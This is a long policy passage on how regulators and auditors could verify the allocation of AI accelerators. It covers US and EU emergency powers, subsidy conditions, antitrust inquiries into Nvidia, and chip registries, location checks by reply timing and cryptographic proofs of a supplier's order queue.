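The same law also lets the government direct supply beyond its own purchases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) sets out procedures for allocating materials, services and facilities. BIS could tell a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, direct it to take or avoid a particular action, or limit how much of a material may go to a given use. The last of these would let officials, instead of Nvidia, decide the order in which customers get chips.

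To control civilian supply, the President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. AI accelerators might well meet the first condition, but the second would be harder to show if the Pentagon could get what it needed with an ordinary rated order.

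Most of the act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the clause that moved the date from 30 September. President Trump signed the extension into law on 2 September (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

The Defense Production Act also lapsed in autumn 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* says that agencies can't award new rated contracts during a lapse, but can arguably keep placing orders under existing ones. The act's protection from liability is permanent, but the power to demand records isn't among the permanent provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, so a lapse would affect the government's access to information as well as the priority its orders receive.

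Congress is considering the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), which would extend the law for longer, to September 2031, but allow the President to use the priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A chip shortage alone would no longer justify a priority order, although a President could declare an emergency over one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would also limit control of a material's general civilian distribution to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April and that no companion bill had appeared in the Senate by August.

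### Europe's crisis powers

The EU's Chips Act, in force since September 2023, contains similar powers but makes them harder to use. The European Commission can ask companies for information in normal times, but they can decline. Its compulsory powers begin only after the Council, which represents the member states, declares a crisis. The Council can do this only if serious disruption causes a significant shortage that prevents critical sectors, such as health, energy, defence and digital infrastructure, from getting, repairing or maintaining essential products. The declaration can last up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it.

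In a crisis, the Commission can require companies to report their production capacity and current disruptions, but only as needed to assess the crisis or possible responses. This is narrower than the 2021 American questionnaire, which covered customers' names. A company that gives false information, deliberately or through gross negligence, faces a fine of up to €300,000, which Nvidia earns in about half a minute.

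The Commission can also place priority-rated orders at a fair and reasonable price. These take precedence over a company's other obligations, and the company isn't liable for contracts it has to break to fill them. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider if it can't fill the order or if doing so would be an unreasonable burden. Ignoring an order carries a higher penalty than giving false information, up to 1.5% of average daily turnover for each working day.

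The power covers only some factories, including plants with a special status under the act and those of companies that accepted such orders as a condition of public support. Neither a large American cloud company nor a European hospital could use it to demand chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

| | US priority order | EU priority-rated order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Government finds it necessary or appropriate for national defence | Council declares a semiconductor crisis |
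| Who must accept | Companies in the US that normally supply the product | Plants with EU status, or companies that agreed in return for support |
| Price | No higher than for a comparable unrated order | Fair and reasonable |
| Other customers' claims for late delivery | Barred if caused by compliance | Barred as far as compliance required the delay |

The Commission opened a consultation on a revised law, known as Chips Act 2.0, in September 2025. To help verify allocation, the revision would have to give the Commission access to orders and delivery dates, because a factory's total capacity can't show which customer it served first.

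### Supply duties in return for subsidies

A government that subsidizes a factory can attach supply duties to the subsidy. Japan did this with the first plant of JASM, TSMC's subsidiary in Kumamoto, for which it approved up to ¥476 billion in 2022. Its subsidy scheme requires recipients to keep producing for at least ten years and to respond to requests for more output when supply is tight. In Germany, the TSMC-led venture ESMC agreed to accept the EU's priority-rated orders when the European Commission approved €5 billion of state aid for its Dresden plant in 2024.

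Neither duty helps buyers of AI accelerators much, because both plants were designed for older processes, used mainly for chips in cars and industrial equipment. A promise to increase output also doesn't determine who receives the chips. JASM could meet the Japanese condition by making 10% more chips in a shortage, even if it sold all the extra chips to one carmaker.

American subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also come with conditions, but the best-known ones restrict where recipients can expand. For ten years, a company that takes the money can't greatly increase its production of advanced chips in China. This affects future supply but doesn't determine which customers are served first. The statute gives American customers no general right to priority, so an auditor would have to read each award contract to see whether it includes a duty to supply.

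Governments could still ask for more in subsidy contracts than they do now, such as a dated copy of the plant's allocation rule and the right to check deliveries against it. They would have much less leverage over Nvidia, which doesn't build factories and so doesn't need subsidies for them.

### How antitrust investigators reach motive

Officials learn little from priority orders and crisis powers about why a supplier delayed a customer's order. Competition authorities have better tools for finding out, because a company's purpose can be evidence in their cases. The US Justice Department can issue a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit. In a criminal case, a grand jury can issue subpoenas. The European Commission can inspect a company's offices unannounced and copy its files.

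With these powers, investigators can get messages between sales managers, drafts of a delivery schedule and notes of meetings with a customer. Korea's competition authority used this kind of internal evidence against Broadcom.

The European Commission's case against Intel shows the value and limits of such records. In 2009 it fined Intel €1.06 billion over its treatment of computer makers that might buy processors from AMD. The evidence included an internal Dell document predicting that Intel's retaliation for a switch to AMD could be "severe and prolonged". The document is good evidence that Dell feared retaliation, but weaker evidence of Intel's intentions.

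In 2022 an EU court annulled the fine because the Commission hadn't properly shown that Intel's rebates could shut out AMD, and the EU's highest court upheld that ruling in 2024. The courts did not overturn the finding that Intel had paid computer makers to delay or cancel AMD products. So an investigator can find a revealing document and still lose part of the case, because the law also requires proof that the conduct could harm competition.

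### Inquiries into Nvidia

Nvidia has told investors that regulators in the European Union, China and elsewhere have asked about its GPU sales and its "efforts to allocate supply". These questions do not mean that the regulators have found a violation.

The most direct allegation came from Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip designer Groq. He told the Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that buyers feared Nvidia would delay their chips if it learned they were talking to competitors. He was relaying what customers had told him and didn't publish any delivery records. Ross joined Nvidia in December 2025 as part of a licensing deal between the two companies.

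In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia in an investigation into whether the company penalised buyers that didn't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia replied that it had asked the department and had not been subpoenaed. Bloomberg later described the request as a civil investigative demand, which could reconcile the two accounts. Neither a subpoena nor a demand is a finding of wrongdoing, and the department can close an inquiry without publishing the documents it collected.

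French officials searched an Nvidia office in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into graphics cards. In 2024 Reuters reported that France's competition authority was preparing charges, but neither step is a ruling.

China has used merger control to impose a supply duty on Nvidia. In 2020 its market regulator let Nvidia buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia continue supplying GPUs and Mellanox products to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law, and said it would investigate further. It gave no details of the conduct.

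Since the 2020 approval, US export controls have barred Nvidia from selling many of its best GPUs to China. If China treated a missed delivery as discrimination, Nvidia could argue that US law prohibited the delivery. An auditor would then need to separate the chips Nvidia wasn't allowed to ship to China from any it could have shipped there but sent elsewhere.

### Why memory buyers struggled to get the evidence

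In the memory price-fixing case that led to guilty pleas from Samsung and Hynix in 2005, Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating with investigators. A conspirator's records are often the best evidence of an agreement, and leniency gives the conspirator a reason to hand them over.

But a federal court dismissed a later case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2022. American buyers had sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in 2018, alleging that they had agreed to limit supply growth from 2016 to early 2018. The buyers pointed to the companies' similar output decisions and to executives' public comments. The companies could have made those decisions without an agreement, since each could see that prices would fall if it expanded too fast.

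The courts ruled that the buyers hadn't alleged enough facts to suggest an agreement. They did so without examining the companies' files, so they didn't determine whether an agreement existed. US plaintiffs can use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, but a judge may first decide whether the complaint is plausible. Buyers who need internal emails to make their complaint plausible can therefore have their case dismissed before they see any.

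The same obstacle could stop Cedar. A complaint that its chips were late while Alder's arrived on time would be weak, because the designer might have followed its readiness rule. Cedar would have a better chance if a sales manager had threatened it in writing, or if a former employee could describe the decision. It would also need a legal claim, because favouring one customer isn't automatically illegal in the US, even for a dominant company.

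### What each power can get

| Power | What officials or lawyers can see | Can the company refuse? | Who sees the answers | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request, as in 2021 | Whatever companies choose to submit | Yes | The agency | Redacted forms and combined findings |
| Demand under the Defense Production Act | Records, premises and sworn testimony | No, while the power is in force | Federal officials | Usually little about individual companies |
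| Audit of US priority orders | Records needed to check the priority | No | Commerce Department | Usually nothing |
| EU crisis request | Capacity and disruptions | No, once the Council declares a crisis | Mainly the Commission | Combined findings |
| Antitrust demand | Order books, emails and testimony about suspected violations | No, but it can challenge the demand in court | Investigators | A complaint or redacted decision, if there is one |
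| Court discovery | Documents relevant to the lawsuit | No, but it can object to particular requests | The parties' lawyers, and sometimes their managers | Evidence used in open court |

Subsidy contracts aren't in the table because each one can set its own terms.

Antitrust demands and discovery give the most access to a supplier's files, but only after someone suspects a violation. They are also so slow that Cedar's accelerators would probably be obsolete before a court decided why delivery was late.

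If Cedar did reach discovery, the designer would ask the judge for a protective order keeping Alder's orders confidential. Protective orders commonly let a company's outside lawyers, but not its managers, read a competitor's records. Cedar's outside lawyers could then compare the two companies' order dates and advise on a settlement, but they could not tell Cedar when Alder had ordered.

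## Chip registries, location checks and cryptographic proofs

If Cedar went to court, its lawyers would have to reconstruct deliveries from files kept for other purposes. Some researchers and members of Congress want companies to produce better evidence from the start. A government could register every AI accelerator, chips could confirm roughly where they are, and a supplier could prove mathematically that it had followed its own rule. Most supporters of these ideas want to stop smuggling or limit dangerous AI training, but customers waiting for chips could use some of the same records.

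### One accelerator's life in a registry

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes starting with a unique ID for every state-of-the-art chip and a registry of those IDs, then adding a chain of custody with random audits, and later monitoring features inside the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also calls for a global registry, combined with know-your-customer (KYC) checks on buyers. The steps below are one way such a registry could work.

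Suppose the registry already exists when a packaging plant finishes Cedar's first 2,000 accelerators. The plant gives each accelerator an ID and reports the ID to the registry. A printed serial number is easy to copy. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip would be a stronger ID, because the chip could use it to sign messages that nobody else can forge. The plant also has to report how many working dies and memory stacks it received. Otherwise it could make extra accelerators and never register them.

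Whenever chips change hands, the seller and buyer both report the transfer. If the designer reports sending 2,000 chips and the server maker reports receiving 1,900, the registry shows the gap within days. When the server maker delivers the finished machines, Cedar confirms the IDs and declares which building the machines are in. Cedar has to update the entry before moving them.

Inspectors then visit at short notice. They pick IDs from the registry and ask to see those chips, and they also pick chips from the racks and look up their IDs in the registry. The second check would catch chips that nobody registered. Asking a chip to sign a fresh message would expose a replica.

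Retirement is a weak point, because an owner could report 1,000 chips as scrapped and then sell them. Cedar would have to return dead chips or have someone witness their destruction. The registry would keep their IDs, so a chip reported as scrapped would attract attention if it were later found in a rack.

These records would settle most claims about quantity, including claims about chips sold through server makers. They wouldn't settle a dispute about places in the queue, because a registry built to catch smugglers wouldn't need to record order dates. Adding those dates would be technically trivial, but suppliers would probably resist it.

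### How soon it could work, and who has to be trusted

The most detailed research is about verifying international agreements on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares inspections with chips that report their own location. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate ways to check how countries use thousands of chips over several months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with commentary.

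| Proposal | Readiness | What a checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Institutions may take years or decades, built up in steps | Regulators, auditors and an international agency |
| Scher and Thiergart: inspections | Could start immediately | That inspectors get in, and that no chips escaped before the first count |
| Scher and Thiergart: chips that report their location | Probably needs better chip security first | That nobody has extracted the chip's key |
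| Baker and colleagues: features inside chips | Open to evasion until research advances | The companies that design and make the chips |
| Baker and colleagues: devices attached to chips | Also open to evasion for now, but some versions would fit existing chips | Devices that both sides have vetted |
| Baker and colleagues: whistleblowers and interviews | Need little preparation | That some employees will talk |
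| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Some parts aren't ready, especially changes to hardware | That tracking, hardware limits and law all work together |
| The draft treaty | Two to five years for secure features in new chips, one to two to retrofit chips that are already tracked | An international inspectorate with access to factories |

These estimates aren't independent. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, and the treaty's estimate of two to five years comes from an earlier report by Aarne and others. Although that report was more than a year old, the treaty's commentary didn't shorten the estimate, citing a lack of significant progress since then.

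The researchers also assume a much tougher opponent than Cedar faces. They want to catch a government with its own intelligence agencies, whereas a chip designer that falsified a registry would risk prosecution and losing its customers' trust. So ordinary inspections and signed delivery records might be enough for an allocation audit.

Features inside the chips are less suited to checking a designer's claims about its own deliveries, because that company also designed the chip and probably wrote its software. A government looking for smuggled GPUs can reasonably use Nvidia's tools, since Nvidia didn't smuggle them. But an auditor checking Nvidia's own claims would want evidence that Nvidia doesn't control, such as an inspector's count or the customer's log.

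### Monitoring every factory

Article VI of the draft treaty would have an international body track new AI chips until they are installed in a declared data centre. The body would monitor the manufacture of HBM and processors, then testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible.

The commentary argues that this is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. Belfield makes a similar point by comparing AI chips with nuclear technology: each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

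There is also a precedent in a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors visit former missile plants for 13 years and weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving them. Chips are much easier to hide than missiles, and an inspector can't tell what a chip does from the outside. The commentary suggests identifying current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI.

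Small stocks of chips would be the hardest to find. According to the commentary, finding a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy, and finding one with 10,000 probably is too, but it is unclear whether inspectors could find 1,000 chips, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The treaty would require countries to declare and monitor any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. It would not create a formal register for loose chips outside such clusters.

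Such a system would produce excellent records of who received what. It wouldn't ensure that chips were divided fairly, because the monitors would approve sales between member countries by default, without checking who had been waiting longest. The treaty would also let its executive council cap annual world production of AI chips. If the cap were below demand, suppliers would have to ration permanently, and customers would have even more reason to want the queue audited.

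### Timing a chip's reply

A chip's report of its own location can't be trusted, because its owner could change the software. Scher and Thiergart describe a test in which a server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. A delayed reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can't be made to seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light.

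Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond through air and 200 through optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A cautious checker assumes the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, in case the link is faster than ordinary fibre. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia, but not in Shenzhen in southern China, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

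An answer after 20 milliseconds would prove little about the chip's location, because the chip could be 3,000 kilometres away or nearby on a busy network. Network delays only add time, so the checker can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. Running the test from servers in several cities narrows the area further.

The chip also has to prove its identity, or a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to reply in its place. The server therefore sends a new random number each time, and the chip signs it with its secret key. If the chip is in Shenzhen, forwarding the number there and back takes too long for the reply to pass as coming from Malaysia. But Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the location by having the computer in Malaysia sign the number.

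With a nearby server and a good connection, the test could place a chip within a few hundred kilometres. That is usually enough to identify a region, but not always a country. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are about 30 kilometres apart, a difference of 0.3 milliseconds by fibre. The test also can't locate a chip that is switched off or still in its box.

Reply times locate a chip too imprecisely to help much in checking who received it. If Alder and Cedar both have data centres near Columbus, Ohio, their chips will have similar reply times. The reply proves which chip answered, so an inspector could look up in a registry who was supposed to have it, but would have to visit to see whose building it was in.

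### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding it and related bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

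The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

The version of the act that Huizenga offered to the House in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would leave much to the Commerce Department, though negotiators may have changed details since. Within a year, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a timed reply, a periodic on-site audit, or a statement from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could therefore comply without requiring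 any chip to report its location.

Commerce could also choose to keep a registry of every exported chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. The act exempts chips inside the United States, so the registry would not include Cedar's and Alder's chips in Ohio.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that the March version called for "periodic" inspections when they should be random or at very short notice. This is a good point, since prosecutors say the conspirators in the Supermicro case had time to set out replicas. Rehman also notes that the original bill gave Commerce 180 days, not a year, to require the first mechanisms, and that improved ones might now take about four years. The June text is also weaker than the March version because it allows, rather than requires,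 Commerce to make companies report chips that fail a check.

It is unclear whether Nvidia thinks chip tracking is feasible. Its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

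Nvidia had already built something similar. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed optional software that estimates which country a chip is in from how long its signals take to reach Nvidia's servers. Huang's Senate testimony about Fleet Intelligence a year later also makes it difficult to argue that locating chips is impossible. But a tool that works for willing customers might not work against a smuggler who can switch it off or attack the chip's key.

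### Sealing the order book

A registry still requires suppliers to reveal their customers to whoever runs it. Cryptography can let outsiders check some claims about a supplier's order book without reading it.

The simplest tool is a commitment, which lets a supplier record an order publicly without revealing it. The supplier combines the order with a long random number, runs them through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes the result. Nobody can work out the order from the fingerprint, and the supplier can't find a different order that produces the same one. When the supplier later reveals the order and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the fingerprints match.

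The random number is essential because orders are easy to guess. Without it, Alder could calculate fingerprints for "Cedar, 15 January" with every quantity up to 100,000 in under a second, and see which one matched.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing someone that a statement about sealed information is true without revealing the information. Suppose Ann can see that one ball is red and another green, but Ben is colour-blind and thinks they are identical. Ben hides the balls behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks Ann whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which is red.

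Software can do the same with numbers. The supplier must pass random tests that it would almost certainly fail if its statement were false, and any customer can check the resulting file.

### Proving the queue with three customers

Suppose the designer's rule is to fill orders by date until the chips run out, giving each customer as many as it ordered, up to what its building can take. The designer has 18,000 accelerators, as in the earlier example of recomputing the queue. Cedar's building can take only 2,000.

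| In the sealed ledger | Birch | Cedar | Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of order | 4 December | 15 January | 9 March |
| Ordered | 8,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Building can take | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Chips left when its turn comes | 18,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Delivered | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The designer publishes the rule and a fingerprint for each of the 15 entries. It privately gives each customer the information needed to open that customer's own date, order, building capacity and delivery entries. The "chips left" row stays sealed, because opening it would reveal how many chips earlier customers had received.

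Under the rule, each delivery *d* must be the smallest of three numbers: the order *q*, the building's capacity *b* and the chips left *r*. The designer can prove this by showing that *q* − *d*, *b* − *d* and *r* − *d* are all zero or more, and that:

(*q* − *d*) × (*b* − *d*) × (*r* − *d*) = 0

The product is zero only if the delivery equals at least one of the three limits. Cedar's differences are 8,000, 0 and 8,000, so the equation holds. If the ledger showed that Cedar's building could take 10,000, all three differences would be 8,000. Their product wouldn't be zero, so the designer couldn't produce a valid proof.

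The designer also has to prove that the dates are in order and that each delivery reduces the number of chips left for the next customer by the right amount. Cedar can then open its own entries and check the proof for the whole queue. Cedar learns that the designer followed the rule, but not who else ordered or how much they got.

Some information can still leak outside the proof. If the designer announced the total of 18,000, Cedar could subtract its own 2,000 and learn that the others received 16,000 between them. The dates on which fingerprints appear could also show competitors when big orders came in.

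The rule has to be exact, too, so this wouldn't work for Nvidia's queue as Huang described it.

### A valid proof from a false ledger

Now suppose Cedar's building could take all 10,000 accelerators. In a queue based on the true order dates, Cedar would get all 10,000 and Alder would get none. The designer wants to favour Alder, so it changes the date of Alder's order from 9 March to 4 January.

| In the false ledger | Birch | Alder | Cedar |
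|---|---|---|---|
| Date of order | 4 December | **4 January** | 15 January |
| Ordered | 8,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Building can take | 8,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips left when its turn comes | 18,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Delivered | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Every equation holds, so the proof is valid. When Cedar opens its own entries, it finds its correct order date, the right capacity and the 2,000 chips it received. The only false information is in Alder's column, which Cedar can't see, and Alder has no reason to complain.

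The designer could make this fraud harder by publishing each order's fingerprint on the day it arrives. Alder's entry would then appear in March, too late to pass as a January order. The designer might still publish the fingerprint of a fake Alder order in January in case it needed one later, so each customer should also sign its own orders. But Alder could sign an order that it hadn't yet decided to go through with, perhaps because the designer had privately promised that it could cancel.

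The ledger may also be incomplete. Suppose the designer had 28,000 accelerators in June but entered only 18,000 and sold the other 10,000 elsewhere. Cedar could check that its own order was in the ledger, but not that all the chips were. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for AI agreements, separating checks on what a country has declared from making sure that it isn't hiding anything else. A zero-knowledge proof deals only with what the designer has declared.

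A registry would help with the missing chips. If the packaging plants signed a statement of how many accelerators they had sent to the designer, the proof could use that figure. The designer would then need the plants' help to hide 10,000 chips. An engineer would still have to visit Cedar's building to find out how many chips it could take.

Since the designer needs an outsider to check the inputs anyway, the same person could also read the ledger and recompute the queue in an afternoon. The proof is most useful if customers don't trust the auditor, or if the designer won't let anyone see the whole order book. Dated commitments are more clearly worth having, because they take almost no effort and give any later auditor a version of the ledger that the designer can't change without being detected.

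### Objections and replies

The direct cost of a registry looks small. If registering and checking an accelerator cost $50, that would add less than 0.2% to the price of a Blackwell GPU that sells for at least $33,000. New hardware would cost more and take years to reach customers. The June version of the Chip Security Act wouldn't require Commerce to demand physical changes to chips for location checks. It would also let the department waive requirements that unduly burden American competitiveness.

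Trade secrets are a bigger problem. In 2021 suppliers refused to give the US government their customers' names even for a one-off questionnaire, and a registry would hold those names permanently. One leak could expose every company's purchases. Sealing the entries would reduce the damage, but somebody would still have to be able to open them, because inspectors need to know which building to visit.

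Location software could also create security flaws. Some operators keep their accelerators off the internet and would have to connect them so the chips could respond to location checks. The June text tries to limit the danger. Nothing in it directs Commerce to require a feature that disables a chip in the wrong place, a kill switch, or a mechanism that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity, but that wording doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them under another law.

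Buyers who worry about surveillance can cite some supporters who want to limit how chips are used. Al Ramiah and colleagues call their system a "Compute Pause Button" and would use it to prevent large training runs. The draft treaty lists switching chips off remotely as a possible method. A company might accept a registry meant to catch smugglers and later find that a government was using it to decide how much computing the company could do.

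Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They suggest limiting verification to very large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A timed reply is less intrusive than an inspection because it gives only a rough location. A registry for allocation audits could be even less intrusive, since it needs to record deliveries but not what anyone does with the chips afterwards.

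Chipmakers fear that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. China has already objected to chips with tracking features. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. A year later China's embassy in Washington condemned the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill. It warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

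Supporters reply that better checks could increase exports. The original bill, in a copy from the House Select Committee on the CCP, anticipated "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries once the US could detect smuggling more easily. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology, made a similar argument to congressional leaders, according to Sputnik (2026), which relayed an NBC report. The companies acknowledged that they would benefit from the law.

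Neither side can test its forecast until the rules exist. For now, the chip shortage makes the supporters' forecast more plausible, because a Malaysian cloud company that refuses a location check will struggle to find as many comparable chips elsewhere. The company may have more choice in a few years if Chinese chipmakers expand. The annual review of foreign competitors in the June text would give Commerce a chance to notice that change.
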